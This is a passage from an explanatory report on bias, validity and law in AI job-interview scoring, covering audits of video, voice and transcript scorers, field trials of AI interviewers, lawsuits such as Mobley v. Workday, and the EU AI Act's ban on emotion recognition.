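The darkened video is one of the better-controlled tests because the woman's performance stayed the same. An actress who puts on a headscarf may have to record her answer again, and small differences in delivery could affect the score. Inverse gives no figures, and each change appears to involve only one person, so the results cannot show how much a typical candidate would gain or lose. Darkening one woman's video also does not show how the software treated people with different skin tones in the same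 light. But a bookshelf should not change anyone's personality score, and one clear failure is enough to show that the software needed more testing.

Retorio replied that such factors count in a normal job interview too. That is a poor defence of a product sold to reduce interviewers' biases, though it is probably true. Retorio's undated *Template external applicant*, which the company provided for employers, describes the AI to candidates as "not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". The journalists did not test that claim directly, but the effect of lighting casts doubt on the part about skin colour. Christoph Hohenberger, a co-founder, said he did not know the details of the journalists' methods and that employers used the software alongside human judgment rather than as an automatic filter.

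His comments appear in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools* (2021), which describes a different kind of experiment, in which the journalist Hilke Schellmann removed the relevant content from her answers instead of changing something irrelevant. She applied for an invented office job and answered every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics.

Curious Thing interviewed her by telephone and twice scored her English 6 out of 9, although she answered in German. She had scored 8.5 when she answered properly in English. MyInterview rated her a 73 per cent match for the job, which put her in the top half of the applicants the journalists had recruited. Its speech recognition had turned her German into meaningless English. A psychologist working with MyInterview said that the algorithm had inferred her personality traits from her voice.

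The experiment involved one person and an input the systems were not built for, but it is a useful check for any employer. If a candidate talks nonsense and the score barely falls, the content of the answers cannot be contributing much to the score.

These tests are more than five years old, and a comparable public test of a current video scorer is hard to find. Retorio now describes its product as a coaching platform for sales and service staff. Eleanor Drage, a University of Cambridge researcher who helped examine the claims made for tools like Retorio's and MyInterview's, said there was "little accountability for how these products are built or tested". Buyers can repeat most of the Bavarian test in an afternoon by submitting one recording several times with different brightness and backgrounds.

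### Names and ways of speaking in transcripts

A bookshelf in the background can't affect a system that scores only the transcript, but a candidate's name or way of talking still can. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested for both effects using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each included a résumé and a self-recorded video interview, which the researchers transcribed.

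They first asked GPT-3.5 to rate the real applicants from 1 to 5 and compared selection rates. Which group passed more often depended on the threshold. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were all imprecise, and the groups might have differed in qualifications.

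A paired test removed that second problem. The researchers changed the name, pronouns, title and college on every application to make eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two genders. To check that the changes worked, they asked the models to identify the applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended ones in more than 90 per cent of cases.

The models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally higher than White applicants. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the cause may be post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour and try to correct its biases.

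The *Supplemental Material* for the published version covers 11 models and converts the rating gaps into differences in hiring rates. These differences are a few percentage points, and are largest when the employer sets the highest threshold. When a model scored the same application again, the rating could change by around half a point on the five-point scale, so a single pair of scores can't prove bias. The average effects were smaller than this variation, and the researchers could detect them only because they had thousands of versions.

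Removing names and pronouns hardly changed the impact ratios for the real applicants, and a simple classifier could still predict race and gender accurately from the redacted text. Jobs, activities and turns of phrase carry much of the same information as names and pronouns.

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, found large gaps linked to those other differences. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old, score anonymised transcripts from 99 Indian and 95 British or Irish-based job seekers. GPT-4o's median scores, on a five-point scale, were:

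| Quality | Indian transcripts | UK transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Gemini's scores followed a similar pattern, except that the difference in self-promotion was not significant. Sentence length, vocabulary, readability and the use of hedging or assertive words did not fully explain the gaps. After the researchers adjusted for these features, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling.

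Not all of this can be attributed to cultural bias. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The UK group also spoke English as a first language. Speech recognition errors could have made some of the Indian participants' answers less coherent, although most of the errors the researchers found in a manual check involved names. The researchers had no human ratings or job outcomes to show what the scores should have been.

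In a paired test from the same study, the researchers gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight names, signalling gender, caste and whether the person came from North or South India. Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender had small effects on two of the four qualities, but these disappeared in a stricter comparison. With only 50 transcripts, the test could have missed small effects.

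Other paired tests change the way an answer is phrased. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), every model tested penalised answers with hedges such as "I think", and about half also treated answers with written markers of a foreign accent differently. The strongest evidence came from Llama-3.3-70B, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, though this doesn't show how many points a candidate loses. Rao and colleagues found no significant effect of hedging in their transcripts. People who hedge in real interviews may differ in other ways that offset the penalty, which is one reason to run controlled tests too.

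### Why audits disagree about who benefits

Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias varied between models. Positive figures here favour White or male names, and negative figures favour Black or female names:

| Model | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
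| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. GPT-5.4-mini's race and gender gaps were not significantly different from zero. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. Gao and colleagues also attribute the reversal to post-training, but only one of their 14 models dates from 2023, so they have little evidence about 2023 models in general.

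GPT-3.5 favoured White names in this audit but minority applicants in the Texas one. The two audits used different versions of the model and very different tasks. In Texas, the model read a résumé and an interview, wrote a summary and then gave several ratings. Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and a job posting reduced to firm, title, place and date, and allowed a one-word answer. A name may carry more weight when the model has so little other information.

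Small changes to the prompt are a less likely explanation. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four times, dropped the summary, left out the interview, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia and told the model to follow American anti-discrimination guidance. GPT-3.5's preferences stayed broadly the same, so an employer is unlikely to remove a bias by asking the model to be fair.

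The type of model matters more. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) studied language models that retrieve résumés to match a job description. Some of these systems discriminated substantially by race and gender, especially against Black men. A chatbot trained to avoid offensive answers may behave differently from a retrieval model, even if a vendor calls both "AI screening".

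Averages can also hide a disadvantage. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Suppose a model advances 50 per cent of White men and White women, 46 per cent of Black men and 54 per cent of Black women. An audit by race alone would find no gap, because the average is 50 per cent for both races, even though the rate for Black men is four percentage points lower than for White men. The race gaps in the table above average over men and women, so they could conceal such a pattern.

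*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2025) found another effect that averages hide. The researchers, who worked at the freelance marketplace Malt, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of freelancer and project on a ten-point scale. On average, a European woman's name changed the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic man's by 0.001, compared with 2.25 for too little experience. However, qualifications and other signals of ability, such as a master's degree or a good reputation, helped some groups more than others.

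None of these audits can show whether a particular product is biased. The employer has to test the model it uses with its own instructions, applicants and threshold, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

### What voice and picture add to the gaps

Group differences can affect a score in more ways when a system uses sound and video. Booth, Hickman and colleagues examined this in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021), using simulated interviews from 733 people. They built models to predict trained raters' hiring judgments from words, voice and visual behaviour, separately and together.

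The model that used only words was the least biased by gender. Adding voice and visual behaviour made the predictions only marginally more accurate and increased the bias. Removing the features most closely related to gender reduced the bias but also lowered accuracy somewhat, and it did not make the visual model fair. The study compared real men and women rather than running a paired test, so the differences may come partly from how people behaved and partly from how the raters judged them. The results still give an employer a reason to demand a clear gain in validity before adding voice or visual data.

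Paired tests with voices give less consistent results. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic voices to read job applications of about ten seconds. Each described a candidate with relevant skills and one or two weaknesses, and the model decided whether the person was suitable. The researchers averaged the absolute difference in decisions between groups, so 0 means the voice never changed the decision and 0.2 means the decision differed for roughly one text in five.

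| Model, interview decisions | Age | Gender | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

These figures do not show which gender, if either, the model favoured. If a model preferred the man's voice for 10% of texts and the woman's for another 10%, it would score 0.2 even though it favoured neither gender overall. Borderline candidates also make reversals more likely. A tester would have to compare two voices of the same gender as well to separate bias from instability.

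Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, used recordings of real people saying the same sentences. They asked 12 audio models to act as an HR manager and describe the speaker's competence, manner, cultural fit and suitable pay. For two groups, their measure for each of these attributes is

100 × ½ Σ |P₁(v) − P₂(v)|,

where P₁(v) and P₂(v) are the shares of each group that receive description v. If a model recommends high pay for 45 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and low pay for the rest, the score is 5.

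On the hiring task, the average across models was only 1.9 for gender and 2.3 for accent. When the same models suggested hobbies for the speakers, the averages were 14.0 and 12.3. The worst model on the hiring task, DeSTA2.5-Audio, scored 7.1 for gender and 9.5 for accent. Qwen2.5-Omni, which had the highest gender figure in the interview test by Wu and colleagues, scored below 0.5 here, partly because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in this measure.

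The low scores may not mean that the models would be fair in a real interview. The actors read neutral scripted sentences, which give an HR manager almost nothing to assess. Four models scored exactly zero for accent, which would also happen if they gave nearly everyone the same verdict. A model that ignores the voice will also pass, and earlier tests found that many audio models make little use of it. Better perception of tone could therefore increase bias, so vendors need to repeat the test after improving how a model processes audio.

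In live interviews, bias can appear when a candidate challenges a decision, so a test of first answers alone can miss it. Wu and colleagues took applications that the models had rejected regardless of the speaker's voice and challenged the decision over up to four more turns. Qwen2.5-Omni reversed its decision for 88 per cent of older men's voices, 71 per cent of young men's and 69 per cent of young women's. The figures for GLM-4-Voice, in the same order, were 95, 91 and 84 per cent.

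A language model used to measure bias can also understate it. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used voice cloning to produce the same words in six English accents and two genders. Three speech models gave less helpful replies to Eastern European accents, particularly in female voices. Human evaluators found stronger differences between accents than a language model acting as judge did. The study did not test hiring, but it suggests that an audit should not be left entirely to another model.

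Disability is harder to simulate than gender or accent. A tester can insert silences into a fluent recording to imitate the blocks in a stammer while leaving the transcript unchanged, but an actor's imitation of autism or facial paralysis would be much less trustworthy. Testers would do better to recruit people with these conditions, have experts rate their answers from the transcript, and check whether the system scores them lower than others with equally good answers.

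### Gaze correction, scripts and coaching

Candidates can also change their own cues. Video software such as NVIDIA Broadcast can redraw a user's eyes so that they seem to look into the lens. This may help a candidate whose camera is badly placed, but the recording no longer shows where the candidate actually looked. Two candidates who behave identically can receive different scores because one of them has the software.

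A candidate can read a script on the screen without special software. If the text is 3 centimetres below the lens and the candidate sits 60 centimetres away, their eyes point about 3° below the lens. Reading a column of text 6 centimetres wide moves their eyes less than 6° from side to side. The best specialised gaze model in the EyeVLM benchmark had an average error of 11°, so a careful reader is difficult to detect from gaze, though someone glancing at a second monitor is easy to notice.

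Looking away is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates read their answers out, and half of them use gaze correction or keep the text near the lens, so only 50 visibly look away. Suppose 15 per cent of the 900 honest candidates, or 135 people, also look away, to think or because of where their camera is. Only 50 of the 185 people who look away, or 27 per cent, would then be cheating. These figures are invented, but looking away becomes weaker evidence as more cheats learn to hide their reading. An unexpected follow-up question about the answer is a better test.

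Coaching is legitimate, but it weakens the cue in a similar way. Suppose eye contact correlates 0.3 with some trait. If coaching doubles the variance in eye contact, and the added variance is unrelated to the trait, the correlation falls to 0.3 × √½, or about 0.21. The score then partly measures who could afford coaching or had read the right advice. Rao and colleagues also worry that AI coaching tools could push Indian candidates towards Western ways of speaking.

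*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) describes 414,000 evaluations in which nine models assessed cover letters that 11 models had written for the same 50 candidates. Equally qualified people received different results depending on which model had written their letter, and letters from models that run on the user's own computer were at a disadvantage. If models that score interviews have a similar bias, a candidate who reads out an AI-written answer could gain or lose because of which model wrote it, without the candidate or the employer being able to tell.

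### Gaps that remain when the pairs match

A paired test measures only part of the difference between groups. Let x₁ and x₂ be the answers of two groups, and a and b the names typical of each. The difference between their average scores is

[mean f(x₁, a) − mean f(x₁, b)] + [mean f(x₁, b) − mean f(x₂, b)].

The first bracket is the effect of the name, which the paired test measures. The second covers everything else that differs between the groups, including experience, accent, phrasing and gaze. *Invisible Filters* found that the first was close to zero for the names it tested, but Indian and UK transcripts still differed by half a point in hireability. Changing a name cannot show whether such a gap is unfair, because that depends on whether the differences behind it matter for the job.

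Equal scores do not make a system valid either. If a man and a woman had both read out the German encyclopaedia entry and both been scored as 73 per cent matches, MyInterview's software would have passed a paired test for gender, even though neither had answered the interview questions.

The most harmful bias can come from cues that a tester leaves unchanged. If a system rewards eye contact, for example, it would penalize an autistic candidate who looks away to think. Swapping the name on the interview would not reveal this bias, because the averted gaze would lower the score equally in both versions.

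## Field trials, complaints and bans

Paired tests cannot show whether real applicants finish the interview, who gets an offer or how long new employees stay. Two large field trials measured some of these outcomes, but neither used software to score faces or voices. Evidence about systems that do this comes mainly from complaints and lawsuits, and courts have tested few of the allegations.

### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

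The largest trial took place in the Philippines, where the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions hires customer-service staff for American and European clients. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. Applicants in a third group of 13,396 could choose between the two.

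The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the recruiters' interview guide, covering up to 14 topics and asking follow-up questions suited to each applicant. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, and decided whether to make an offer.

The interviews were audio only, and no software scored the applicants' tone. The agent turned speech into text before its language model chose what to ask next. Recruiters listened to the recordings, and spoken English was one of their four criteria, so an applicant's voice could still affect the decision.

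In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group. The difference of 1.03 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.6 points. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, only 15 per cent had predicted a higher offer rate, and 61 per cent had thought the AI interviews would be worse.

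The researchers attribute this result to the agent collecting more useful information. Its interviews covered more topics on average, and 42 per cent of them met the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39 per cent of the recruiters' interviews. That difference is small. Another possible explanation is that recruiters were more lenient towards applicants they had not interviewed themselves. In the human group they judged interviews they had conducted, while in the AI group they judged recordings, and they knew which interviews the agent had conducted.

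Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to remain after a month. These results make it less likely that recruiters had just lowered their standards, because the extra recruits should then have been more likely to drop out. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

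About a quarter of the applicants came to a recruitment centre in person. There, human recruiters interviewed applicants face to face, but the AI interviewed them by telephone. For this group, the experiment changed the medium as well as the interviewer, and recruiters could not see the applicants whom the AI interviewed. If the benefit was larger for this group, that might indicate that appearance had been distorting the recruiters' judgment.

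When applicants could choose between the AI agent and a human recruiter, 78 per cent chose the agent. Those who did had lower test scores on average than those who chose a recruiter. In a survey, 3.30 per cent of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 per cent of the human group. But only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and it measured perceived rather than actual discrimination. The agent had technical problems in 7 per cent of interviews, and 5 per cent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI.

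Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study in which letting applicants choose helped employers and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews. This offsets some of the time the agent saved.

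The results come from entry-level jobs with very high turnover, where staying for a month counts as success. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

A second trial suggests that an AI interview can be a useful early filter. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 36,862 applicants for junior software jobs either to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that began with an AI interview. Human interviewers, who did not know which route a candidate had taken, later passed about 53 per cent of those from the AI route and 29 per cent of those from résumé screening. The trial compared the AI interview with résumé screening, so it does not show that the AI interviewed better than a person would have.

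### Recorded interviews that half the applicants skipped

Researchers at Monash University in Melbourne and their colleagues studied asynchronous interviews, which are closer to the products that score candidates automatically (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026, *A Brave New World of Hiring*). They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications and randomly assigned the applicants to a recorded interview, a live Zoom interview or no interview. People in the no-interview group only had to click a link to confirm their interest.

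| Next step | Applicants invited | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% |

The Zoom group is the better comparison, although it was small, because clicking a link takes almost no effort. Recording an answer required no scheduling and gave applicants time to practise, yet far fewer people did it. Strong applicants dropped out as well. Among those with the top 10 per cent of résumé scores, 92 per cent clicked the link and 44 per cent completed the recorded interview.

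Applicants were 6 percentage points less likely to complete a video interview than an audio one. Telling them that an AI would assess them lowered completion by a further 3 points, though that difference could be due to chance. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although women and men completed the link step equally often. An employer that calculates impact ratios only from scored interviews would miss this gap.

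To find out why people dropped out, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job advertisements and an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35 per cent of applicants, compared with 21 per cent among those invited to a live one. They also rated the process less fair, giving it 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. People who thought that more applicants had been invited, or that the process was less fair, said they were less likely to take part. Discomfort with technology did not significantly predict how likely people said they were to take part.

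The second half of the study compared scores for the 1,019 people who completed a recorded interview. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts without analyzing voice or face. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the same answers and scored them. The researchers do not name the vendor, but its method matches HireVue's, and they thank Liff, lead author of the HireVue validation study, for feedback.

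The two sets of scores correlated only 0.43. The AI rated women and under-represented minorities higher than the recruiters did, and the researchers describe the resulting shortlists as more diverse. Men made up 59 per cent of the candidates. They made up 63 per cent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48 per cent of the AI's. Those shares imply the following impact ratios:

recruiters: women's rate / men's rate = (37.1 / 41.2) / (62.9 / 58.8) ≈ 0.84

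AI: men's rate / women's rate = (48.1 / 58.8) / (51.9 / 41.2) ≈ 0.65

The recruiters' shortlist would pass the four-fifths rule, but the AI's would fail it, with men as the disadvantaged group. The women may have given better answers, so this does not prove that the AI was unfair. The candidates had also applied for three different jobs, and the gap between men and women in the AI's scores fell from 0.19 to about 0.10 points when the researchers adjusted for candidates' characteristics. Still, an employer could not treat the AI's shortlist as free of legal risk just because it contained more women.

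The AI's and the recruiters' lists of the top 10 per cent of candidates are too different in size to compare, because so many candidates tied on the recruiters' scores that their list contained about a quarter of all candidates. The gap between these lists looks even larger, with men making up 42 per cent of the AI's and 63 per cent of the recruiters'.

About a year later, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn. Candidates whom the AI had scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers used both scores together, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction.

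The AI's scores predicted who got a new job or role better than the recruiters' scores did, but both were weak predictors. The AI's scores explained 2.0 per cent of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14, while the recruiters' scores explained 0.6 per cent, a correlation of about 0.08. Part of the gap exists because most candidates had only one human rater. Agreement between raters was 0.66, so averaging four of them would raise the recruiters' correlation by about 16 per cent, to 0.09. The AI would still be ahead, though in the joint analysis the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

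Whether someone found a new job is also a poor measure of how well they work. Someone who stayed in an excellent job would count as a failure, and someone who interviews well may find work easily without being better at it. The outcome therefore tests whether the scores predict success in the job market, which depends heavily on other interviews.

The recruiters could hear every candidate and see many of them, while the AI had only transcripts. The recruiters' predictions were weaker, possibly because voices and faces distract as much as they inform, but the study can't establish this because the AI had also been trained on more than 125,000 rated interviews. The recruiters also had problems unrelated to video: their scores varied with the time of day, and they gave similar marks to all five of a candidate's answers. A direct test would give the recruiters only the transcripts.

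The researchers built the shortlists afterwards from the scores. They do not say who made the final hiring decisions, so the trial shows whom each method would have favoured but not what happens when an employer relies on it.

### HireVue's retreat from faces

HireVue had the best-known commercial system that scored faces. In October 2019, the Washington Post reported that facial movements could account for 29 per cent of a candidate's score, a figure that came from HireVue's chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon. In November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. EPIC argued that HireVue's secret, unproven scoring was unfair to candidates, and that the company misled people by denying that it used facial recognition.

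That dispute was partly over the term "facial recognition", which usually means identifying a person. HireVue said it did not do this, but it did analyse candidates' facial movements to assess them, which is likely to concern candidates more. The commission has not publicly brought a case over the complaint.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments the year before. It said that advances in language processing had made candidates' words more predictive, and that visual analysis no longer added significant value. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, attributes the decision more to public outcry. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has less reason to keep a controversial feature if it adds little predictive value.

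HireVue's stated reason is a claim about incremental validity, which is how much a feature improves predictions beyond what the other features already provide. The claim fits the research on recorded interviews, in which the images often added little to what the words already predicted. Vendors rarely play down a feature they have sold, as HireVue did publicly, but it did not release the data needed to check the claim. The 29 per cent figure doesn't contradict it, because a feature can have a large weight in a score without making the score more accurate.

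HireVue was still analysing intonation after it dropped facial analysis, as EPIC pointed out in 2021. By 2022 the company stated that it did not assess tone either, and its current scores come from transcripts. Faces and voices are no longer scored directly, but the transcripts still depend on speech recognition, which is central to the next dispute.

### A deaf applicant and a disputed transcript

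In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and its customer Intuit, a financial software company. They acted for D.K., an Indigenous and deaf woman who had worked at Intuit in seasonal roles since 2019. She uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. According to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), her supervisor encouraged her to apply for a manager's post that required a HireVue video interview, but Intuit rejected her. The feedback included advice to "practice active listening".

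The complaint, filed with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), alleges that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf and non-white speakers, and so lowered her chances. Separately, it alleges that Intuit refused her request for captions made by a person, which would have let her follow the instructions and questions. The alleged refusal would be a problem even if no software had scored her.

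HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was mistaken because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit also denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, the claim of biased scoring is much weaker, though a poor automatic transcript could still have influenced a person who read it. The refusal of captions would still be in dispute. Neither agency appears to have announced a finding.

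The EEOC had by then withdrawn its guidance on AI and discrimination, but the underlying laws had not changed. An employer can still be liable for the effects of a vendor's tool.

### A video interview as a lie detector

In Massachusetts, a job applicant used a much older law that bars employers from requiring a lie-detector test and makes them state this ban on job applications. The law covers polygraphs as well as other devices and written examinations used to judge a person's honesty.

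Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS and recorded a HireVue interview in which he answered questions such as what integrity meant to him. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, he alleged that software from the emotion-recognition company Affectiva analysed candidates' facial expressions, eye contact and voice, and that CVS used the results to judge their honesty. He also said that CVS had not given the required notice.

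CVS argued that Baker had no injury that entitled him to sue, and that individuals could not enforce the notice requirement. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2024. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided how the software had worked or whether the interview was a lie-detector test. The case still shows that the way vendors describe their products can create legal risk, because an employer that advertises or buys a measure of "integrity" may fall under a lie-detector law that would not apply to a measure of communication skills.

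### A test in which applicants read the faces

The complaint over Emotify, a product of the testing company Criteria Corporation, concerns a test that shows applicants faces and asks them to match the expressions to emotions, as a measure of "emotional intelligence". Emotify does not read the applicant's own face, as this kind of hiring software usually does.

ACLU (2026) describes the complaint that the ACLU and its Northern California branch filed with California's Civil Rights Department on 6 October. Their main argument is that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions. Federal and California law both prohibit employers from making medical or disability-related inquiries before a conditional job offer. If the test is likely to reveal a disability, giving it to applicants could be unlawful even if nobody intended to diagnose them. The ACLU and its branch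 also argue that Emotify may exclude autistic people who could do the job.

Criteria could answer that some jobs require people to read others' reactions, and that testing this ability is no more medical than testing arithmetic. The ACLU's announcement does not include a response from the company. California's department had only just received the complaint, which is a request for an investigation, so the claims in it are not findings.

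Barrett and colleagues found that people who feel an emotion make the predicted face less than half the time, so an applicant who picks the "correct" emotion for a photo may know the conventional label without being able to tell what a colleague feels. Evidence that the scores predict performance in a particular job would be a better defence of such tests than evidence that applicants agree with the answer key.

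The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's AI video interviews, including worse performance for disabled applicants and people with accents. Those concerns apply to software that scores the applicant and need evidence separate from that in the case against Emotify.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against the software company Workday, does not involve video. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports the allegation that the software blocked him before employers had considered him.

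Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions. It says the tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer asks for. In July 2024, the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the main claims to continue on the theory that it could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it.

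Under the first of those rulings, a vendor of interview software may face a discrimination claim directly if an employer hands it part of the employer's traditional role in rejecting applicants. A vendor whose scores only help a recruiter choose between candidates has a better argument that the employer still makes the decision. That argument would be harder to make if score thresholds removed low scorers before anyone watched their recordings, as in HireVue's example flow chart.

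In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The court approved the collective under the federal age-discrimination law, though IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026) describes it as open to people with disabilities. The court did not decide whether the tools discriminate, and the suit was still unresolved in August 2026, when The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) appeared.

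### The European ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans the sale or use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The article mentions the workplace but not job applicants. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, issued the same month, treat recruitment as part of the workplace and give emotion recognition during hiring as an example of a prohibited use. An employer therefore can't avoid the ban by arguing that a candidate isn't yet an employee, or by having a recruiter make the final decision.

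Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only to software that identifies or infers emotions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as the face, voice or posture. The article itself does not require biometric data. The Commission takes that condition from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system and from the recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the law.

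| What the software does with an interview | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Concludes from the face or voice that a candidate is nervous or happy | Prohibited |
| Records that a candidate smiled or spoke loudly, without inferring a feeling | Outside the ban |
| Detects tiredness or pain | Outside the ban, because these are physical states |
| Tracks the eyes to check for hidden notes | Probably outside the ban |
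| Judges the mood or content of a written transcript | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |
| Scores extraversion or confidence from the face | Unclear |

The entry on eye tracking is based on the Commission's example of an online exam, where software is allowed to track students' eyes to detect unauthorised material if it does not infer emotions. The same reasoning should apply to an interview.

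The ban depends on the kind of data a system uses, and it does not cover text-only scoring. It prohibits a system from inferring anxiety from a trembling voice, but not from the words "I was terrified". Most current HireVue-style scoring is therefore outside the ban, though a system that analysed the words and also used pitch or pauses to infer mood would be prohibited.

Personality and "confidence" are the hardest cases. The recitals list emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and excitement. Extraversion is a lasting trait rather than an emotion, so a vendor could argue that scoring it from a face is permitted. But the system of Hu and colleagues first identifies an emotion and then uses it to score the trait, so an employer that used such a system on European candidates would be inferring emotions. "Confidence" could mean a passing feeling or a stable trait, depending on how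 the vendor defines it and trains the system. SAP's video screening product raises the same question.

Recruiters are unlikely to qualify for the exceptions. Under the guidelines, "medical or safety reasons" has a narrow meaning that excludes general monitoring of stress or burnout at work. The guidelines allow emotion recognition in personal training, as long as the results do not reach the people responsible for HR decisions or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. A sales coaching tool could therefore be lawful for practice but become unlawful when a manager uses its output to decide promotions.

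The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article more broadly or more narrowly. Software that falls outside the ban may still count as high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. High-risk software is subject to separate testing and oversight duties.

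## What continuous monitoring and outcome analysis require

A test before launch covers one version of the software and one set of recordings. Employers then use the system for months or years on other people, often after the vendor has changed it. Monitoring should catch *drift*, a change over time in a system's scores or errors. Outcome analysis takes longer, because the employer has to compare its decisions with later results, including how well new employees did the job.

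### Where drift comes from

Updates cause the most abrupt changes. In a transcript-based system, the vendor can replace the speech recogniser, the language model or the scoring model separately. Suppose a new speech recogniser halves the errors for native English speakers but makes as many as before for everyone else. The gap between groups grows even though no group's transcripts get worse. Gao and colleagues found that different language models slightly favoured different groups, so a new model can reverse a bias. A vendor that rents its model from another company may not control when the model changes.

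A change in the applicant pool can change the impact ratio even when the software stays the same, so an audit from a year with few applicants is a poor guide to a year with many. Suppose that scores in two groups are normally distributed and that one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations below the other's. If half of the higher-scoring group pass, 38 per cent of the other group do, and the ratio is 0.76. If applications then surge and the employer raises the threshold so that only 10 per cent of the higher-scoring group pass, 5.7 per cent of the other group do, and the ratio drops to 0.57.

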